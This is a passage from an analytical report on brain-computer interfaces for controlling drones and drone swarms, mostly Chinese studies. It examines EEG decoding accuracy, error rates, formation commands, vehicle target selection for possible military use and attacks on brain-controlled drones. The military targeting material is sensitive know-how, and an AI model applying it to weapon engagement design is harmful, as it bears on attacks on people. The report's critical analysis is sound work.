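Both papers combine a new controller with a new "paradigm", the BCI researchers' word for the stimuli and tasks that produce the brain signal. The Chinese paper calls the paradigm 压缩感知, the usual term for compressed sensing. This is a mathematical technique that reconstructs a signal from far fewer measurements than usual, provided that most of the signal's components are zero. For example, if a recording contains only three of a thousand possible frequencies, a few dozen well-chosen measurements can be enough to find them.

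The English paper, however, uses the name "compressed-perceptual visual evoked potentials". The word 感知 can mean either sensing or perception, and the English abstract describes spatial perception as a weakness of remote brain control. The team may therefore have compressed what the operator sees, perhaps by condensing the drone's surroundings into a simpler display, rather than the EEG recording. Neither abstract makes this clear, but the name suggests the operator gives commands by looking at stimuli on a screen, as with the SSVEP boxes.

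The controller is easier to explain. In an open-loop system, the computer decodes "right", the drone flies right for a set time, and nothing checks where it ended up. A closed-loop controller measures the result and corrects it. The simplest kind sets the drone's speed in proportion to its remaining error:

v = K (x_goal − x)

Here x is the drone's position, x_goal is where it should be and K sets the strength of the correction. With K at 0.5 per second, a drone that a gust has pushed 0.4 metres off its path moves back at 0.2 metres per second, and slows as it gets closer. BIT's "human-machine" loop probably also includes the operator, who sees where the drone has gone and uses that to choose the next command. The abstracts don't give the team's own equations.

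A person who can make only one selection every few seconds is too slow to correct for gusts, so it makes sense for software to make those corrections. *Brain-Computer Interface for Shared Controls of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, argues in general terms for combining the strengths of humans and computers. It also warns that this is hard because people and machines have very different "decision spaces".

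Eight people flew navigation tasks with the BIT system. The mean time was 100.46 seconds and the completion rate was 0.95, which could mean either the share of tasks completed or the average share of each task completed, since the abstract does not define it. Liu and colleagues report that these results were significantly better than those with an open-loop controller on the same kind of drone, but their abstract gives no figures for the open-loop version. According to the English paper, the system also significantly reduced the operator's workload.

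The comparison shows that better control software helps a brain-controlled drone, but it doesn't show how much the brain signal contributed. A joystick with the same closed-loop controller might have been even faster. The trial also tested navigation, not reconnaissance, which requires the operator to notice things in the video. An operator who must keep looking at a stimulus to steer has less time to do that. To test the military use, the team could hide objects along the route and count how many the operators find.

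### Detecting an emergency from the operator's EEG

Another BIT team, in the school of mechanical engineering, used EEG to detect an operator's reaction to danger, without the operator choosing a command. In *Neural Signature and Decoding of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Emergency Scenarios*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted software to recognise from the EEG that a drone was about to crash.

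Eight volunteers watched videos that a real drone had recorded in underground car parks. In each trial, they saw a clip of safe flight followed immediately by one that led up to a collision with a wall, pillar, fire hydrant or similar object. They pressed a key when they thought the drone needed to avoid something, but they could not steer it.

On average, voltage dipped at the back of the head about 0.2 seconds after the emergency clip began and at the front after about 0.6 seconds. The researchers link the early dip to the brain's automatic response to something unexpected and the later one to preparing to act. Their software examined the latest second of EEG every 200 milliseconds and declared an emergency after two positive results in a row. It detected 90.31% of emergencies within a second, taking 431.95 milliseconds on average, with a false alarm rate of 12.70%. The reported accuracy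 of 88.81% is the average of the detection rate and the share of safe-flight results that were correct.

The software may have learned partly to recognise a sudden change of scene, because its "emergency" training samples came from the half second around the switch between clips, while its "normal" samples came from about three seconds earlier, in the middle of a clip. The researchers knew that the switch itself could affect the brain, and they showed that switching to an emergency clip produced deeper dips than switching to a safe one. But they did not train the software to tell those two switches apart. In a real flight, the video has no cuts and a pillar grows gradually larger, so the reaction may be weaker and harder to time.

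False alarms would also be frequent. At 300 results a minute, a false-alarm rate of 12.70% would produce about 38 false alarms per minute of safe flight. Many would come in clusters, because consecutive one-second samples share four-fifths of their data, and software could merge each cluster into a single alarm. Even so, the drone could still brake needlessly several times a minute, and an operator would soon want to switch it off.

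Even a correct alarm shows only that the operator has reacted to something. The autopilot still has to identify the obstacle and choose which way to turn. With a distance sensor, a drone could avoid a concrete pillar without the operator's help. EEG would be more useful for dangers that the drone's software does not recognise, such as a thin cable. In a swarm, the software would also have to identify which drone's video the operator was watching.

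The volunteers were already pressing a key, but Liu and colleagues don't report how quickly they pressed it, so readers can't tell whether the EEG gave an earlier warning than the key press.

### From one drone to a group

Early brain-controlled drones flew alone. New Atlas' *Brain power multiplied for drone swarm control* describes Flying Buddy 2, a drone from Zhejiang University that flew forward when its pilot thought "right". Thinking "left" slightly turned the drone, and thinking "left" strongly made it take off or land. The thoughts had little to do with the movements because the designers assigned the patterns that the software could recognise to the commands a drone needs.

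Researchers at Arizona State University then applied the idea to groups of drones. In *Brain Computer Interfaces for the Control of Robotic Swarms*, Karavas (2017) measured EEG while people watched simulated swarms draw together or drift apart, and found signs that changes in the swarm's spread affect brain activity. He then built a hybrid system in which the operator used both imagined hand movements and a game controller to fly a small group of quadrotors through a rectangular hoop. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Drone Control*, the EEG signals made the group contract or expand.

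This division is sensible because the user handles a continuous job such as steering by hand and uses the brain signal to adjust one property of the whole group. Press coverage made the brain control sound more direct, with New Atlas writing that the user watches the drones and pictures them doing what they should do. In Karavas's thesis, however, the hybrid system's mental tasks were imagining the left hand, imagining the right hand and resting.

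The Arizona system let an operator wearing 128 electrodes direct up to four robots. It performed worse when the operator was tired, stressed or distracted. The researchers had to recalibrate it for every new user, and again when the same user came back on another day.

*Towards Brain-Computer Interfaces for Drone Swarm Control* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), from Korea University, tested whether people could direct a swarm by picturing its behaviour instead of imagining hand movements. Seven volunteers watched a simulated swarm of fifty drones hover, split into two groups, disperse or gather. They then stared at a fixed point for three seconds and pictured the same behaviour for four seconds. Software classified the EEG as one of the four behaviours.

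It was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By the formula for information per selection, that accuracy gives about 0.05 bits out of a possible 2. The volunteer with the lowest score, 28.4%, may have done no better than chance. The team analysed the recordings afterwards, so no volunteer's brain signals moved the simulated drones. The experiment is far from working control, but its commands are interesting because they describe group behaviours that make no sense for a single drone.

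In a 2020 Chinese patent application, *Novel unmanned aerial vehicle group brain-computer cooperative intelligent control method* (CN111638724A), engineers at Northwestern Polytechnical University argue for using brain signals to command a group of drones instead of one. They say that a single brain-controlled drone can do too little to be useful and that controlling it for long tires the brain. A fully automatic fleet, they add, risks crashing when it meets something unexpected, because its programmers cannot prepare a formation for every environment.

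The researchers let the operator choose a formation by imagining a movement, looking at a flickering stimulus or blinking deliberately. A computer decodes the choice and sends it to the fleet, and the drones cooperate to reach their new positions without further input. To get twenty drones through a gap, for instance, the operator selects "line" once instead of moving each drone separately.

The argument about tiredness is convincing and matches the Beihang team's case for mission-level orders. The argument about unknown environments is weaker, because the operator can only choose among preprogrammed formations. The operator also has to notice the gap soon enough, which depends on the display. The engineers list frequent messages and delays within the fleet as another problem to overcome, but commanding the drones as a group does not remove them, since the drones still need to coordinate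 their positions. The published summary contains no flight test. The engineers wrote that no related research existed in China at the time.

### Two operators and six hand movements

Six years later, researchers in the same city tested a system of this kind in flight. Li, Bian and colleagues described it in *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm*, published on 21 August 2026. Most of the team's affiliations are with Xi'an University of Technology, and one is with the University of Hong Kong. The "group" in the title refers to the two operators, who wear EEG caps at the same time. One chooses how the drones move, and the other chooses their formation.

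Each operator can grasp, point a finger or give a thumbs-up with either hand, which makes six movements. Operators physically make these movements, and sensors record the electrical activity of their muscles along with the EEG. A screen also shows two flickering boxes. Each signal has a different meaning for each of the two operators.

| Signal | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Left grasp | Up | Horizontal line |
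| Right grasp | Down | X shape |
| Left thumbs-up | Turn left | Vertical line |
| Right thumbs-up | Turn right | W shape |
| Left pointing | Forward | V shape |
| Right pointing | Backward | T shape |
| Flickering box 1 | Land | Initial formation |
| Flickering box 2 | Hover | Keep formation |

The study's text says the boxes are for take-off and landing, while its command list includes landing and hovering but not take-off. The drones presumably take off by some other means.

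The boxes flicker at 7 and 8 hertz. The software calculates the brightness F of each pixel in each frame as

F = | P − (255/2) (1 + sin(2πfn / f_s)) |

where P is the pixel's brightness in the original image, from 0 for black to 255 for white, f is the flicker frequency, n is the number of the frame and f_s is the screen's refresh rate, 60 frames a second. A black pixel in the 8-hertz box has a brightness of 222 in the first frame, 254 in the second and only 17 in the fifth. A white pixel does the reverse, at 33, 1 and 238. The sine wave lets the screen show 8 hertz even though one cycle lasts seven and a half frames, which a box that was simply on or off could not match exactly.

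To find out which box an operator is looking at, the software uses canonical correlation analysis. It compares the EEG recording X with a set of reference waves Y for each frequency and calculates

ρ = max corr(w_Xᵀ X, w_Yᵀ Y)

The weights w_X combine the electrodes into one signal, and the weights w_Y combine the reference waves into another. For each frequency, the software finds the weights that maximize the correlation ρ between the two signals. If ρ is 0.52 for 8 hertz and 0.31 for 7 hertz, the software treats the 8-hertz box as the one the operator is looking at.

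The researchers trained four small neural networks to recognize the hand movements. Three each use a different feature of the EEG: the shape of the wave over time, its strength in five frequency bands, or its pattern across the scalp. The fourth uses the muscle recordings. Each network gives a probability for each movement, and the software averages the four networks' probabilities with equal weight.

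As with voice and gesture, weighting the signals equally can let the less reliable one determine the result. Here, three EEG networks with low confidence can outvote a muscle-signal network with near-total confidence. Li and colleagues plan to set the weights through training instead.

The two commands go to a pair of 87-gram DJI quadcopters, which flew indoors with one leading and the other following. The operators choose the direction and the shape of the formation, and the drones' own flight-planning software calculates how each drone gets into position.

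The study used real flights, which puts it ahead of the Korean simulation. But it flew only two drones, which can only form a line, while a V needs at least three and a W needs five. Li and colleagues report that the swarm changed to a V-shaped formation, but the flights can show at most that the drones received the command and took the first two positions of a V. The study also used as many operators as drones, which is the staffing problem that swarms are supposed to solve.

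### Reading the 88.89%

The team reports 88.91% accuracy in offline tests and 88.89% in flight. The offline figure is the average of two results. The software identified the correct hand movement out of six 79.20% of the time, and the correct flickering box out of two 98.61% of the time. The average hides the lower accuracy for hand movements, which cover all six steering and formation movements. For one participant, the software identified only 55.65% of hand movements correctly, but a perfect score on the boxes raised the combined figure to 77.83%.

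Giving landing and hovering to the more reliable signal was a good decision, and "hover" lets the operator stop the drones, which the 2022 voice and gesture system didn't allow. However, the software as described always picks whichever box matches better. The researchers don't describe how it recognises that an operator is looking at neither box or keeping both hands still. One step of their test flight requires the second operator to do nothing, so the system must have had some way to handle this. Without one, it would have a version of the Midas touch problem.

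The eight participants flew the drones in five pairs, so some people must have taken part more than once. Each pair gave 36 commands, counting each person's separately, and the software decoded between 31 and 33 of them correctly. If errors are independent, both commands in a joint order would be correct only 79% of the time, and all nine individual commands needed for the planned flight would be correct about 35% of the time.

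The description of the flight also doesn't match the command list. In one step, the first operator signs "turn left" and the drones are supposed to fly forward; in another, the same operator signs "forward" and they are supposed to turn right. In a third, the second operator signs a V and the drones form a vertical line. These may be errors in the write-up, but they make it hard to know what the researchers counted as correct.

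Li and colleagues report no delay between a command and the drones' response. Each trial had two seconds of preparation, two of movement and two of rest, so an operator could give at most one command every six seconds. For the hand movements, that is about 14 bits a minute, within the range achieved by the people who spelled with four flickering boxes.

In 2023, researchers reported 90% accuracy with a virtual-reality interface for drone swarms, nearly the same as the pairs in Xi'an. The similarity means little without knowing how many options each system offered. At 90% accuracy, a choice between two options conveys about 0.53 bits, while a choice among eight conveys about 2.25. A virtual scene might also help in a way that accuracy figures don't measure, by showing the formation and the flickering stimuli together so the operator can give a command without looking away from the drones.

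Results are also hard to compare across the wider field of systems that use EEG to control movement smoothly, for example by turning a series of separate decoded commands into a gradually changing speed. In *Review of Non-invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Continuous Motor Control*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that researchers have no standard way to evaluate such systems and that many studies remain limited to specific tasks in controlled surroundings. The completion rate of 0.95 in Beijing likewise cannot be ranked against the accuracy of 88.89% in Xi'an.

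### What a healthy operator would gain

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is obviously useful to people who cannot move their hands. A soldier or rescue worker with two working hands could steer with a joystick and land with a button, so for them a BCI has to offer some advantage over manual controls.

Duan, Xie and colleagues used a BCI in *Brain Computer Integration Controlled Unmanned Vehicle for Target Reconnaissance* because the vehicle's operator needs both hands for the joystick and cannot also turn the camera in time to search for a target. The operator instead controls the camera with seven signals, including four visual stimuli and a blink. The joystick still controls the driving, so a wrong BCI command only points the camera the wrong way for a few seconds. Duan Xu and Xie Songyun are also among the inventors on the patent application.

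The Xi'an system loses this advantage because its operators need their hands for the commands. They cannot hold a joystick or a rifle while giving a thumbs-up. The EEG may not be necessary either. An older decoder that used only the EEG's frequency bands reached 74.02% on the hand movements, and the new one, which adds more EEG features and the muscle signals, reached 79.20%. Li and colleagues do not report a result for the muscle signals alone. NUDT's wristband recognized five gestures without any EEG, so an operator might lose very little by removing the EEG cap.

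Watching the flickering boxes leaves the operator's hands free but occupies their eyes. An eye tracker can also detect which box someone is looking at, without electrodes or flicker. EEG may have one advantage over an eye tracker. A box produces a strong rhythm in the EEG only while it flickers and the operator attends to it, so a brief glance at the rest of the screen would not set off a command. For landing two small drones in a room, however, a physical button would be quicker and more reliable than a signal that is wrong one time in seventy.

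Brain signals may be better suited to monitoring the operator than to controlling the drones. Karavas suggested that a BCI could also track how tired and how engaged a user is, which might prevent accidents. *Military application prospects and challenges of brain computer interface technology* (Liu, Li and Zhou, 2024), a paper from NUDT, lists the detection and regulation of cognitive states among its keywords, along with human enhancement and the repair of nerve damage. A joystick cannot detect that its user has stopped paying attention. If brain signals showed that the operator of a large swarm was drowsy, software could sound an alarm or delay a decision, and an occasional mistake would do little harm.

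Both uses require a system that works in everyday conditions. Global Times' *Chinese researchers developed world's first 'dual-loop' non-invasive BCI system* (2025) describes a system from Tianjin and Tsinghua universities. Its loops differ from the one in BIT's controller. According to R&D World, the decoder keeps adjusting to the user's changing brain signals after an initial training period, while the user adapts to the decoder. This should help with signals that drift from day to day and may remove some of the daily recalibration that the Arizona team needed, but it will not keep electrodes in place under a helmet or stop a moving vehicle from adding noise.

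No published results for these drones compare EEG control with a joystick on the same flight. A fair comparison would keep operators' hands busy with another task while they turn a camera or change a formation using EEG, voice, an eye tracker and a foot pedal, which would be hard to outperform.

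## Choosing a target with brain signals

The brain-controlled drones in Beijing and Xi'an responded to orders about movement and formation. A system from Wuhan instead lets an operator select one vehicle in a drone's video by looking at it. Wang, Li and colleagues described it in March 2026 in *UAV Target Detection and Tracking Integrating a Dynamic Brain–Computer Interface*. They work at Wuhan University of Technology, a Wuhan equipment company, the Beijing Institute of Technology in Zhuhai and the Ordnance Sergeants School of the Army Engineering University.

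The system points a camera at the selected vehicle but does not fire at it. It uses only one drone, although the researchers suggest extending the method to formations. They name emergency rescue and the civilian drone economy as uses, and the army school's involvement suggests some military interest too. The study gives an idea of how well brain signals could let an operator pick out one object among several, which a target-level command requires.

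The approach dates back to at least 2018, when *Using Variable Natural Environment Brain-Computer Interface Stimuli for Real-time Humanoid Robot Navigation* described software that detected objects in a robot's video, made each one flicker at one of three frequencies and sent the robot to the object the user looked at. In Wuhan, the objects are cars in traffic, so the flickering has to move with them.

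### From the video to the camera's motors

The camera hangs from the drone in a gimbal, a motorised mount that steadies and turns it. A small computer on the drone runs a modified version of YOLOv11, a neural network that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,850 aerial photographs, taken 50 to 120 metres up, in which annotators had marked only vehicles. They also replaced some of the network's calculations with ones that process only part of the data, which helped raise its speed from 32 to 59 frames a second.

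The detector treats every frame separately, so a tracking program called DeepSort matches the boxes in each new frame to the vehicles already being tracked. It predicts each vehicle's next position from its movement, then compares the prediction and the vehicle's appearance with the new boxes. If car 4 was at pixel 300 and is moving right by 10 pixels a frame, its predicted position is about 310, and a similar-looking car at 312 keeps the number 4. The program typically needs three matching frames to confirm a new vehicle and drops a lost one after thirty. Thirty frames last about half a second at 59 frames a second, so a car hidden under a bridge for two seconds could get a new number.

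The drone sends its video and the vehicles' positions to a ground station, which draws a flickering block over each vehicle. The blocks flicker at nine frequencies, from 8 to 15 hertz in steps of one, plus 17. As in Xi'an, the flicker follows a sine wave, which here varies each block's transparency. The researchers also use four timing offsets, which combined with the nine frequencies could in principle distinguish 36 blocks, but their tests used no more than nine vehicles at once.

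The operator sits about 60 centimetres from an ordinary monitor, wearing a cap with dry electrodes, and looks at one vehicle. The resulting SSVEP reveals which block it was. To recognise the frequency in a short, noisy recording, the decoder looks for a set of weights w, covering both electrodes and moments in time, that maximises

(wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w)

Here S_b measures how far apart the average responses to different frequencies are, and S_w measures how much responses to the same frequency vary. Suppose one set of weights puts the averages for 8 and 9 hertz 6 units apart, with a typical spread of 3. Another puts them 4 units apart, with a spread of 1. The second set scores four times as high, because 4²/1² is 16 and 6²/3² is 4.

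Estimating S_w properly takes many recordings, but a practical system may get only five for each target. Wang and colleagues therefore blend the estimate with a much simpler one:

Ŝ_w = (1 − λ) S_w + λ (trace(S_w) / d) I

The second term is a simple estimate that assumes equal noise in every direction, where d is the number of features, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the estimate's share of the blend. Blending makes the decoder less likely to treat a chance pattern in five recordings as real. The decoder also tries several time delays, because the brain's response to flicker takes longer in some people than in others.

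Once the decoder has picked a vehicle, the ground station sends that vehicle's number to the drone. A closed-loop controller on the drone then turns the camera to centre the vehicle in the picture. The controller corrects for the vehicle's current offset from the centre, the accumulated offset and how fast the offset is changing, and it adjusts the strength of these corrections as it runs. The software then follows the vehicle without further brain signals, so the operator can look elsewhere.

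### Two accuracies of about 92%

In the main experiment, participants watched prerecorded drone videos of traffic. In each trial, a blue box marked one vehicle for two seconds, the blocks flickered for four seconds, and the participant rested for two. For ten people with basic training, the software identified the marked vehicle 91.48% of the time from one second of EEG.

Five more people took part without training. Accuracy across all fifteen participants was 85.31% with one second of EEG, which implies an average of about 73% for the untrained five. The same decoder without the team's improvements reached 80.49%, and an extended form of canonical correlation analysis, the method used in Xi'an, reached 74.57%. The extended method rose to 89.38% with 1.8 seconds of EEG, so much of the new decoder's advantage is speed.

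The second headline result is 91.98% accuracy from 1.2 seconds of EEG. The drone did not fly in this test, although Wang and colleagues summarise it as taking place under "50 m flight conditions". They mounted the drone on a mechanical rig that imitated flight movements, above a screen playing traffic video filmed from about 50 metres. They explain that they had built the system from consumer-grade parts and could not guarantee a safe flight in the local radio environment. The three participants with the best earlier results made 54 selections each, and the software got 149 of the 162 right.

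| Test | Participants | EEG used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video, trained participants | 10 | 1.0 s | 91.48% |
| Recorded video, everyone | 15 | 1.0 s | 85.31% |
| Recorded video, the three best | 3 | 1.2 s | 97.53% |
| Drone on the rig, the same three | 3 | 1.2 s | 91.98% |

The error rate of the three people on the rig more than tripled from the earlier test, from 4 errors in 162 trials to 13, even though the two close headline figures seem to show that the drone hardware made no difference. Camera shake or the switch to decoding the EEG live may be responsible, but three people are too few to tell. The researchers expect bright light outdoors to weaken the flicker on the screen, and a real flight would add wind and an unreliable radio link.

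The speed of the system is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues give the information transfer rate on the rig as 42.42 bits per minute in their text and 101.06 in a table. The standard formula gives about 2.53 bits for one selection among nine vehicles at 91.98% accuracy, or about 19 bits per minute at one selection per eight-second trial. A practised operator could select faster by skipping the cue and shortening the rest, but the study did not test anyone working at their own pace.

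A cue always showed participants which vehicle to select, so the accuracies measure how well the software identifies that selection, not how well a person chooses among nine moving vehicles while the blocks flicker.

### What a second selection costs

At 91.98% accuracy, about one selection in twelve is wrong. If the errors are independent, ten selections contain at least one mistake about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9198^10), or 96% at the untrained participants' 73% accuracy. On the rig, the gimbal followed every output, right or wrong, and the participants saw the result on the video. Following every output would be indefensible with a weapon, though a camera that turns to the wrong car wastes only a few seconds.

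A designer could make the software wait for two matching selections before it acts. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the eight wrong vehicles, a pair of selections has three possible outcomes:

- both are right, with a probability of 0.9198² ≈ 84.6%;
- both pick the same wrong vehicle, with a probability of 0.0802² / 8 ≈ 0.08%;
- they disagree and the operator has to start again, which happens 15.3% of the time.

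Only about one accepted selection in 1,050 would then be wrong, and the risk of at least one mistake in ten accepted selections would fall from 57% to about 1%. But two selections need 2.4 seconds of EEG, and repeating the failed pairs raises the average to 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.2 for a single selection. With the experiment's eight-second trials, each accepted selection would take almost 19 seconds.

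The real gain would be smaller, because errors are not spread evenly. In the Wuhan data they mostly occurred between the neighbouring frequencies of 8 and 9 hertz. In the worst case, if every error selected the same neighbouring frequency, about one accepted selection in 130 would be wrong. Software could reduce these errors by changing the vehicles' frequencies for the second selection, so that no two vehicles have neighbouring frequencies both times. This would do little to prevent errors caused by a tired operator or a badly fitting cap, which would affect both selections.

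*Control System of Robotic Arm Based on Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials*, a Chinese study in augmented reality, describes a more flexible system. It combines a voting rule with a prediction to adjust how long the stimuli flicker, so a clear signal can produce a command sooner than a weak one. Users chose among twelve options in an average of 2.18 seconds and completed a jigsaw puzzle with the arm. The puzzle tolerates more errors than a weapon would, because a misplaced piece is easy to pick up again.

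Repeating a selection also doesn't prevent accidental ones, where an operator looks at a target without meaning to select it. Wang and colleagues argue that EEG avoids this "Midas touch" problem because a passing glance is too short to produce a stable rhythm. But a long, puzzled stare, which would also trigger a selection based on dwell time, produces the same rhythm as a deliberate choice, so two readings would agree. No trial let participants look around freely, so their claim that EEG avoids the problem remains untested.

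A button would deal with both problems. *Electroencephalography (EEG), electromyography (EMG) and eye-tracking for astronaut training and space exploration* (2022), a review, questions whether SSVEP selection is usable without a safety function such as a confirmation button, because the user may look slightly to one side and select the wrong option. It also suggests using a button to switch the flicker on, which would let a drone operator study the traffic before selecting a vehicle. Wang and colleagues intend their system for operators whose hands are busy flying, but a joystick has room for a button under the thumb. The software could highlight the vehicle it has decoded and wait for a press before turning the camera. If the operator checked the highlighted vehicle before pressing, most of the 8% of selections that are wrong would only cause a delay.

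### Vehicles that never get a box

The decoder can only return a vehicle that the detector has found. If the detector finds 95% of the vehicles in view and decoding accuracy is 91.98%, the operator would get the intended vehicle 87.4% of the time. Raising decoding accuracy to 100% would increase that to only 95%. If the operator looks at a vehicle that the detector has missed, a decoder that always reports the best match will return a different one.

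The detector did well on the team's own photographs. Its mean average precision was 0.985 when its boxes only had to overlap roughly with the annotators' boxes, and about 0.85 under a stricter set of overlap requirements. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed vehicles and false finds. The photographs showed ordinary traffic, so the detector could easily miss a vehicle under a camouflage net, the kind a military operator would most want to find.

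The limit of nine frequencies is also a problem because Wang and colleagues assign them in the order vehicles enter the view. On a road with twelve vehicles, the last three to arrive would presumably have to wait for a free frequency, even if the operator cared only about one of those three.

Misclassification is a separate danger. The annotators marked only vehicles, so the network has no category for an ambulance or a school bus, and people get no flickering block. A fuel tank that the network mistakes for a lorry does get one. The operator has to make all these distinctions from video taken high above the road, with the blocks fitted closely over the vehicles. If the blocks are solid, as the description suggests, they hide each vehicle for part of every flicker cycle while the operator is looking at it.

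A tracking error can also undo a correct choice later. If two similar white vans pass under a bridge together and the program swaps their numbers, the camera follows the wrong van even though the EEG reading and the operator's judgement were both correct. The team reports that every vehicle kept its number in the video clips used for the EEG tests, but acknowledges that recognising a vehicle after a long disappearance needs more work. A camera operator would probably notice the swap eventually, but if an armed drone attacked based on the earlier selection, the operator would have to notice it within seconds.

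A swarm would add the problem of matching vehicles between cameras, which does not arise with one drone hovering over recorded traffic. The same lorry might be number 3 in one drone's video and number 7 in another's, so the software would have to link the two numbers before the swarm could act on "number 3".

The 2018 robot had a partial remedy for objects its detector missed. Its display alternated between flickering objects and flickering navigation arrows, so a user could still drive towards a missed object. A drone operator could similarly use arrows to move the camera, or draw a box around a missed vehicle by hand.

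### The operator's share of the decision

Wang and colleagues call their design "human-in-the-loop" and say it gives the operator the dominant role in choosing among targets. This fairly describes the selection step, because the software doesn't rank the vehicles or propose one. The operator picks an individual object, which no one was seen doing in the CCTV broadcasts. Wang and colleagues also claim that the design avoids the unreliability of fully autonomous vision, but this is overstated, because the same vision software lists the vehicles before the choice and tracks the chosen one afterward. They say the system reduces the operator's mental workload, but report no workload scores and no comparison with touching the vehicle on a screen.

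Other researchers want software to take part in the decision, an approach known as shared control. One reason is that the signal is weak. In *Brain-controlled operator model-driven deep reinforcement learning for adaptive brain-machine collaborative control*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe brain control as slow and laborious because of the limits of EEG decoding. In *Brain-Controlled Wheeled Mobile Robots*, Yu, He and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University try to quantify how much authority the user has when a person and a controller drive a robot together.

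*Brain-Computer Interface for Shared Controls of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* proposes an arbiter for drones, a program that sets how much weight the human's decision gets based on their measured emotional state. The aim is to protect the aircraft from both human and machine mistakes.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the choice of target. Suppose the operator selects vehicle 3, while the software gives vehicle 5 a score of 0.9 and vehicle 3 a score of 0.1. If the operator's weight is 0.6, vehicle 3 wins by 0.64 to 0.36. If the sensors detect distress and the arbiter lowers the weight to 0.4, vehicle 5 wins by 0.54 to 0.46, and the arbiter overrules the operator.

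Distress may be a sign of confusion, but it may also mean that the operator has just seen children beside vehicle 5. This kind of blending is sensible for steering around a tree, where the operator and the software share a goal and the average of two good routes is often acceptable, but a choice between two vehicles can't be averaged. The Wuhan design is better because it divides the work by stage. The software lists the possible targets, the operator picks one, and the software follows it, so an investigator with a good log could find out where a mistake came from.

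### Attacks on the signal and the link

Deliberate interference could also change a selection. In *Research on Security of Low-altitude Brain-Computer Interface and Human-Machine Integration Technology*, Dai and Zhang (2025) list ways to attack a brain-controlled drone. An attacker might intercept or alter unencrypted EEG, change a command on its way to the drone, take over the radio link or feed the drone false satellite positions. The authors come from a police university and a telecommunications university in Beijing, and their paper discusses these risks but reports no experiment of its own.

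Most of these attacks threaten any drone. The simplest one against the Wuhan system would be to change the vehicle number that the ground station transmits, which requires no knowledge of EEG. But the brain interface makes tampering harder to notice. An operator used to 8 wrong selections in every 100 would be unlikely to suspect an attacker who altered 2 more, whereas a single wrong selection would stand out on a touchscreen that almost never picks the wrong vehicle.

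Interference can also be accidental. Dai and Zhang write that electromagnetic noise lowers decoding accuracy by 20% to 30%, though they cite no study for the figure. A drop that large would reduce the rig's 91.98% accuracy to roughly 62% to 74%, and ten selections would then almost always include a mistake.

Proposed safeguards include encryption, with keys derived from the operator's own brain waves among the options, backup hardware, and software that compares the brain signal with expected behaviour and switches to manual control when the two differ too much. Manual takeover is a good fallback if the operator has controls within reach and knows what the drone is doing. However, an operator who suddenly rejects a target could also trigger this check. It would be safer to act on any stop signal at once and check only signals to proceed.

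Dai and Zhang also point out that responsibility is hard to assign when interference or a faulty algorithm causes a brain-controlled drone to injure someone by accident. Some of the uses they suggest would make this harder still. In one, operators use a BCI to aim lasers at a hostile drone's camera or battery. In another, a system starts jamming automatically when the operator's EEG shows a P300 response to an illegal drone. A P300 shows only that the operator has noticed the drone, so someone who recognised it as a lost hobby aircraft could set off the jammer before having any chance to decide against it.

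## How much of an engagement each interface leaves to the operator

The Wuhan system lets an operator select one vehicle out of nine, while the gesture systems let an operator move a drone or a group but not select anything. The table applies the five questions to these and other Chinese systems.

| System | Who names the target | What the operator sees | Time to decide | Can the operator revoke an order? | If the link fails |
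|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC touch, gesture and speech, 2018 | No target in the test | Live video with graphics, map, flight data | Not reported | Not reported | Drones gain autonomy to finish the task |
| Voice and gesture, 2022 | No target command | Simulated city | Not reported | No gesture for stop or cancel | Not reported |
| Drone group chat, 2023 | Operator describes the object and confirms the find | Photograph, drones' messages | Drone waits for the answer | Can refuse the find; later recall not reported | Not reported |
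| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Pilot authorises weapon release; who proposes the target is not reported | Radar data, icons, text | Drone waits for the answer | Can refuse release; later recall not reported | Not simulated |
| NUDT touchscreen table, 2024–2025 | No attack; operator picks an area or ranks fires | The robots and the screens beneath them | Not reported | Gestures for stop and pause | Not reported |
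| Ji and colleagues, 2025 | Operator describes a site, software identifies it, operator confirms the plan | Plan summary, code, video, thermal images | Drones wait for confirmation | Can reject the plan before take-off | Not reported |
| Zou and colleagues | Language model | Not reported | New orders every 30 seconds, no approval step | Can change priorities during the operation | Not reported |
| NUDT 200-drone test, 2026 | Not reported | Live status of the drones | Not reported | Not reported | Drones plan their own paths and keep searching |
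| Atlas, 2026 | People set the kind of target, software picks the vehicle | Test range, swarm, target, video from a drone | Not reported | Not reported | Swarm can finish the task, according to CETC's engineer |
| Xi'an two-person EEG, 2026 | No target command | Flickering boxes; the rest is not reported | One command every six seconds | "Hover" and "land" | Not reported |
| Wuhan EEG selection, 2026 | Operator picks from the vehicles the software has found | Drone video with flickering blocks | Four seconds of flicker per trial | Not reported | Not reported |

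A person demonstrably decides about an individual object, site or weapon release in four of the eleven systems: the group chat, the rescue planner, the fighter pilot's drones and the Wuhan camera. Only the pilot's drones carry weapons, and they have flown only in simulation.

The largest gaps in reporting concern time, revocation and lost links. A gap doesn't show that a system lacks a safeguard, because engineers who test a drone in a laboratory have little reason to report what it does under jamming. In the three systems with a reported response to a lost link, the drones continue operating.

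### What the input device changes

A hand moving left produces the same sensor reading whether the designer has assigned it to "turn left" or "attack the vehicle on the left". Different inputs can also leave the operator the same kind of decision. Participants at NUDT's table used EEG, muscle signals and gaze, each mainly to decide where the robots should go.

Replacing the EEG cap in Wuhan with a touchscreen would change the device but not the autonomy behind it. The system would register the wrong vehicle perhaps once in a thousand selections instead of about 80 times, and the limit of nine vehicles, which comes from the flicker, would disappear. But the operator would still judge the vehicles from the same video and choose only among those the detector had found.

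If the engineers kept the cap and changed the software so that the drone attacked the selected vehicle, the accuracy would stay the same, but each of the 80 errors would become an attack on the wrong vehicle.

The device therefore affects how often an order arrives intact, how long it takes and whether the operator can point at a single object. Operators can do so with touch, gaze or flickering blocks, but not with the published gesture vocabularies. The software determines what happens after the order arrives, so an interface's accuracy, even at 95%, does not measure how much of an engagement the operator controls.

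### Directing a swarm with yes-or-no answers

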